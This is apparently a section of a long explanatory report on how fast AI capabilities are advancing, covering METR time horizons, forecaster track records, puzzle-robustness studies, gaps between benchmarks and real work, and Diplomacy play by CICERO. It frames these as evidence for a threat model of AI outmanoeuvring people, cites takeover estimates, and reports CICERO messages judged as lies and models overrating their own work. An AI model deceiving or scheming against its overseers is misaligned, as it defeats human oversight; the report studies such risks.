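| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
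| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These numbers are approximate because METR corrected an error in its calculations that March, after publishing them. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* raises the possibility that the speed-up reflects METR's choice of tasks, because AI companies put so much effort into coding. As a check, it looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and finds that progress there also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. One reader replied that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier pace after o3. But METR fits both horizons with the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not really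 a separate measurement.

Part of the rise in time horizons may also come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour, so much of the progress between them was within this easier range, while the gains since then have been above it.

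METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, for example, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the growth from one model to the next would look the same. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend.

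### Why measurement is getting harder

METR looks for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks the model fails, and METR is running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay skilled professionals for days of work, and some of them give up.

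A few successes or failures can move METR's estimate a long way. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned people to take the noise in the measurement seriously, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16, so the model's limit could have been two working days or two weeks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that by November recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take about a working week.

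METR (2026) relied less on a single number when it reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. It based this judgment mainly on one test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

Longer tasks of the same kind would not show how well models handle work that depends on judgment and has no automatic score. METR's capability update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks closer to research itself, many of which involve such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered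 none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Grades like these are slow to collect, and experts can disagree about them. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. But automatically scored tasks also have a weakness. AI companies can train models on anything a computer can score, so a model may do better on METR's tasks than on ordinary work of the same length. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for employees in a trial on Epoch AI's own work.

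Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Nobody has measured one for negotiation or deception. METR also says that the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would be hard to estimate for any skill, because this would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, almost all of them free of errors.

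### No opponent

None of these tests includes an opponent who responds to the model. The answer to a FrontierMath problem stays the same whatever the model tries, and so does the truth of a theorem. METR's tasks, as Ord noted, involve no other agents, so even a time horizon of a month would not show that a model could handle a month of bargaining.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing whether a system can outmanoeuvre an opponent, because some of its games have characters that get in the player's way. But the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In a version of the test that let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model dealt with a maze with patrols by writing one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. This worked because the patrols follow fixed rules. A human guard who noticed that an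 intruder always knew the route would change it, or pretend to keep to it and ambush the intruder.

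## Whether progress beat expert forecasts

In June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI had passed the level many experts expected by then. The Canadian Press (2025) reported his remark without any forecast to compare it with. The remark is partly about what people used to believe, and memory of that is unreliable, so the best check is predictions written down in advance. Several groups have collected these since 2021.

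### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would get on four tests. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%.

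The forecasters were somewhat unlucky on MATH, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts closed. But Steinhardt had also paid a second group, Samotsvety, to predict the score for 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, even though 2026 was four years away.

Forecasts improved the following year. Steinhardt registered personal predictions for June 2023, and the MATH result of 69.6% was slightly below the middle of the predicted range (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Experts who gave numerical forecasts also did better than Steinhardt had expected from informal conversations with colleagues.

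In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The table shows the chance each group gave to four results that later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts' odds | Superforecasters' odds |
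|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these results had been independent, the experts' odds would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' odds about 1 in 32,000. But better language models drove all four, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

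The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. For example, they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended existing trends.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

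| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (below Tier 4) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
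| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they were not typical. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Progress on benchmarks in 2025 therefore roughly matched the expectations of people who already expected it to be very fast. Even they underestimated revenue by almost half. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, describes being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

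The best record for 2026 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In October, Todd (2026) scored some of the panel's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Other forecasts come from two of the institute's publications, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

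| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 14% (median expert) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

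The panel made the time-horizon forecast in April and May 2026, and METR's next update nearly reached the forecast value before the survey closed. Todd attributes some of these misses to the change of pace in 2024. Nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts were furthest off on unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. A year later, LEAP's experts were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to Todd, AI produced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow, in September 2026. Todd had put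 the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### Where progress was slower than forecast

AI progress in the first half of 2025 was slower than Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

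Greenblatt also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 15 hours by mid-November 2026, but by then models could reportedly finish tasks that take about a working week. Greenblatt's correction therefore looks too cautious.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described faster progress than most forecasts. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, for example, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace by October 2026.

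Bold public predictions have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, counted one success and four failures by September 2026. The success was the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold. The failures included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to draw much of a conclusion from, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen.

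### Why surprises are hard to count

The way people remember and report forecasts can exaggerate how often AI beats them. Steinhardt's 2021 contest is usually remembered for MATH, but it also included a test of recognising images altered to fool the model. Progress on that test was somewhat slower than forecast, a result few people mention. Public statements have a similar bias. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, calls for tools to slow AI development. In it, the researcher Stephanie Chan describes being "surprised again and again" by the pace. Colleagues who found progress disappointing had little reason to sign.

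The choice of questions also matters, because most scored forecasts are about benchmarks, the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest. A benchmark is easy to score because it gives a number on a fixed date, while effects in the world are often open to argument. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, readers disagreed over whether AI could write a high-school essay that would get a good mark, and whether it had beaten people at the computer game StarCraft, where one system beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. Revenue is the main exception to the focus on benchmarks, and forecasters underestimated that as well.

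Allowing for these caveats, AI has progressed faster in mathematics and programming than most surveyed experts and superforecasters expected, though it has mostly lagged behind the timetable of the most aggressive forecasters.

### What surveys of experts ask

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. That is 69 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

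The forecast date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set and then merged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that choices in both steps can change the headline year.

The newest of these surveys is LEAP's from April and May 2026, which at least 264 experts and superforecasters answered. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

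- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date from 2050 to the late 2050s.

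An earlier LEAP question shows how wording can mislead even the people running a survey. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would then choose each description as the closest to reality. The figure for rapid progress was 23%. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, so the figure isn't the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers objected, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also points out that even the "slow" description was close to AGI, so anyone who expected less progress than that had no option to choose.

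### Individual estimates in late 2026

Some prominent researchers expect major milestones far sooner than the panel does. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform highly skilled professionals in every office occupation, so part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the different definitions.

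Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. A system that met Hassabis's standard would need to bargain and deceive as well as people do, whereas one that met Legg's might bargain no better than an average person.

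Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would take control away from people, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His estimate depends on how the systems are disposed to act and how well people can defend themselves, as well as on how capable the systems are. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

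Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research changed quickly that autumn. A superhuman AI researcher is a system that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance that one would exist before 2029. By November, the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a 2027 arrival slightly below 50%.

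Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast that anticipated AI's recent success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, dismissed it as "pure fantasy". He was wrong about the mathematics, but other doubts don't depend on it. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed that Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, then said two to three years again about 20 months later. A forecast can also be too vague to be proved wrong. The last prediction in this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it comes with no definition, so nobody will be able to grade it fairly.

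### How much weight expert opinion can bear

Forecasters' track records so far do little to settle these disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions in its 2022 tournament and their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. That is largely how Erdil differs from those who expect AGI soon.

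Expert opinion is therefore useful evidence about how fast test scores are rising, particularly when many people give numbers in advance. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will outwit people, because forecasters have hardly any scored questions on that subject to learn from. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. Forecasters gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI dropped the category that April, so nobody could score their answers.

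## Reasoning on altered puzzles and in real work

A high test score can mean that a model has learned a method that works on any problem of the same kind, or only that it has learned to answer the questions on that test. Researchers can tell the difference by changing the questions, as they did with puzzles in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, AI companies and research groups were also publishing figures on how well models do ordinary work, where nobody has clearly defined the problems beforehand.

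### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 ways to make 50 versions of the test. Each question could be solved by the same steps in every version.

A student who understands the method should do about equally well on every version, but many of the models didn't. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made a small difference. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered ones.

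The researchers also made the questions harder by adding conditions to some, such as a discount on any phone bill over $10, and irrelevant facts to others. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

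| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92% | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The second column of scores is weak evidence for this, because a model that gets 90% of such questions right in the long run will often score anywhere from 84% to 96% on a particular set of 100 by luck. The researchers acknowledge that the drop is not significant under a different statistical test, which their critics prefer.

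The last column is harder to dismiss. School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so training on them rewards a model for using every number it finds. But some of the added facts were confusing. One question asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview wrongly left out the ones to be donated, but many people would also hesitate over that question.

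Being easily distracted would be a serious weakness in a contest, because opponents distract each other on purpose. A supplier, for example, might hide a bad clause among harmless ones. Among the models that did well on the original questions, o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, had the smallest drop in accuracy when irrelevant facts were added.

### Bigger puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles bigger until the models failed. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

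Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, almost always solved the puzzle with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were big enough. As the puzzles neared that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were far from their length limit. On two of the puzzles, the models failed at about the same size even when the researchers gave them the solution method and asked them only to carry it out. The paper treats these results as a sign that such models have a fundamental limit.

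Part of the collapse would happen even if a model's skill at each move stayed the same. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its moves right and never repairs a mistake. By the formula for long plans, it will solve the puzzle with seven disks about 88% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with twelve disks less than 2% of the time.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with ten disks, yet with twelve it made a mistake before move 50. It also did badly on a puzzle in which three actors and their three agents cross a river in a small boat. The solution has only 11 moves, and the model got about four right. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. If so, a puzzle's familiarity mattered more than its length.

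Lawsen (2025) objected to the experiment within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Some of the river crossings had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, and the researchers had marked models as failing for not solving them. That was a mistake, but it doesn't explain why models failed with three pairs, which can cross.

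Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting their token limit. Writing down one move takes about ten tokens, so the full answer for 13 disks needs about 82,000, and the researchers had allowed only 64,000. But most of the models failed before nine disks, where the answer needs only about 5,000. Lawsen attributed this to models cutting long answers short even when they have tokens left, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

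In the most important reply, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for a firm figure. The program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

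Still, a limit on how many steps a system can track unaided matters little if it can run programs, just as nobody would judge a fraud investigator by how well they do accounts in their head.

AI companies have since replaced all the models in both papers, and newer ones do much better on comparable tests. GPT-5, for example, managed 2,176 running additions, which is more steps than the Tower of Hanoi needs with 11 disks, and GPT-6 Astra coped well with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The tests differ from the old puzzles, but these results make it hard to argue that reasoning models as a class break down on long procedures or unfamiliar rules.

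### When the answers leak

Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then repeat an answer instead of working one out. This can happen by accident, because anyone who collects text from the web is likely to pick up questions from a popular test like GSM8K.

Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case of contamination in model scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but models scored lower. Contamination would produce this pattern, since the 2024 questions had been public for longer, although a stronger group of students in 2025 could also explain the human scores.

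Newly written problems guard against contamination because they can't appear in training data collected before they were written. This protection weakens once the problems are public, which is one reason Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath secret. Unsolved problems, such as the one about 3-SAT, are safer still because they have no known answer that could leak.

Neither precaution addresses Chollet's objection that developers can train a model for a particular benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to schools preparing students for the SAT. New problems of the same type won't reveal such training, so the best check is to try the model on a different kind of work.

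### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring mostly means watching for known warning signs. Serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so it is probably harder to get right without knowing that system well.

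Other tests show the same unevenness. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 tasks from fields such as law, chip design and biology. It came first overall but was still weak at software engineering. If a model's abilities in mathematics and programming can differ like this, even though a computer can check answers in both, its mathematics scores are an even weaker guide to how well it bargains.

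OpenAI's figures, unlike benchmark scores, depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. Researchers are likely to pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all two-to-four-hour tasks could be well below 46%. As agents improve, though, researchers will trust them with harder work, which makes progress look slower than it is.

The company published earlier figures in September. According to The Rundown AI, the company's success charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

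That matters for step 2 of the argument. An agent that needs help in the middle of a long task can still be very useful to a colleague, but it would do worse in a scheme against people looking for signs of trouble, unless a human accomplice kept correcting it.

AI is evidently worth paying for even when it only partly succeeds. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

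### Epoch AI tries to replace its staff

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do the tasks in his job, and it failed all of them. His colleagues then built a larger test from their regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models must find the background information and use the necessary tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standard it applies to its employees. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

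Hong tested six recent models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor.

A score of 82% means most of the work was good, so failing every task sounds worse than it was. But in the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt, and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

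Overrating its own work is probably the model's most relevant fault for strategy, where no automatic check would stop it from committing to a bad plan. One small organisation's tasks aren't enough to establish how common this fault is.

METR (2025) found a related gap between passing automatic tests and producing usable code. It gave agents 18 real issues from two open-source software projects and marked the results both with automatic tests and by hand. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use without further changes, because it lacked proper tests or was poorly written.

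### How large is the gap?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam used the benchmark scores of each company's models to estimate their 80% time horizon, then compared it with figures from inside the company. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

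Naam's numbers imply that the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmarks suggest six or seven hours. Both the internal and the benchmark estimates need a closer look.

METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models well, so Naam extrapolates the benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. This probably overstates the time horizons of OpenAI's models, because strong mathematics results raise their overall scores considerably, while time horizons are based mainly on software tasks.

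The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a set of issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, METR might count five hours or more for a task that OpenAI counts as one hour. That alone could explain a good part of the 33.

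The tasks also differ, because someone has normally completed METR's tasks before, whereas a researcher's request may be vague, or impossible with the data available. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, who added a reply to the essay. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach an 80% threshold overall. If more than one in five is impossible, even an agent that completes all the others will fall short.

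At 50% success, the ratio falls from 33 to about 12. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which together with the 12-minute figure puts their 50% horizon at around two hours. Under METR's formula with b = 1, the 50% horizon on the benchmark is four times the 80% horizon, or about 26 hours. This rough calculation suggests that agents fail at many short tasks in real work, as well as at long ones.

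The gap remains despite all this. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, a view supported by METR's own results on work that needs judgment. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published similar data, though its models are among the best at software.

Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, which nearly tripled the odds of success, from 0.30 to 0.85. With b = 1, the horizon also nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. That is only slightly slower than the 3.6 months Faisal gives for METR's benchmark trend, and a flatter curve would imply faster growth.

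Both could be true if agents improved on long tasks while vague or impossible requests kept lowering their success rate on short ones. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, so at the faster pace agents would need roughly two years to do in OpenAI's offices what benchmarks suggest they can do now. At the pace Naam describes, they would need much longer.

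## Contests between models and people

Games give the most direct evidence on step 2 of the argument, that skill at long problems is also useful for planning against an opponent. Unlike most ordinary work, games involve someone who wants the player to fail, and because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, researchers can repeat the same contest many times. But they cover only the easiest case of outmanoeuvring people, a bounded contest against individuals.

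In some studies models play people, and in others they play each other. Wins over other models are weaker evidence that a model could outmanoeuvre people, because it may win by exploiting faults that people don't share. Apart from forecasting, the main contests with people may also be out of date, because they used models from early 2026 or before. Newer models do far better on unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

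### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and try to control a majority of the map's supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all give their orders simultaneously. An army can support another player's attack, so much of the talk is about who will help whom, but players are free to break their promises.

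In 2022 the technology company Meta built CICERO, the first AI system to play the full game at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it joined a language model to a separate planning program:

1. The planner predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses CICERO's own moves, and the moves it wants from the player it is talking to.
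3. The language model writes a message that fits those moves.
4. Filters throw out messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would be bad strategy.

CICERO's language model had 2.7 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. It learned how players talk from nearly 13 million messages sent in games between people. CICERO based its messages on the moves it planned to make, so they were mostly honest.

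Meta entered CICERO anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. Meta says CICERO faced 82 human opponents.

The planner learned partly by playing against itself, but with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues had found this penalty necessary. An earlier program, trained by self-play alone, was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, even when players did not talk, because it had learned a style that potential human allies did not expect. Self-play, which also improved the small models in the SPIRAL experiment, may therefore be a poor way to prepare a model for contests where it needs people's help.

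CICERO's earlier results did not show whether it won by talking or by moving its armies well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats. Copies of CICERO won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. CICERO was still clearly stronger. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

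To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. An attempt succeeded if the other player then made a suggested move that had not been in the plan. People persuaded each other in 21.1% of attempts, and CICERO persuaded people in 10.9%. In games between copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

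Unlike the league players, the players in this study knew that some of their opponents were machines. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although an automatic but rather inaccurate count found that CICERO broke its commitments less often than the human players did. Distrust of machines may therefore explain some of CICERO's weakness at persuasion, and an AI system that people took for a person might be more persuasive.

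CICERO beat people at a game full of negotiation mainly by planning better. Today's language models are far more fluent than CICERO, but most of them play without a separate planner, so we can't predict from its results how well they would do.
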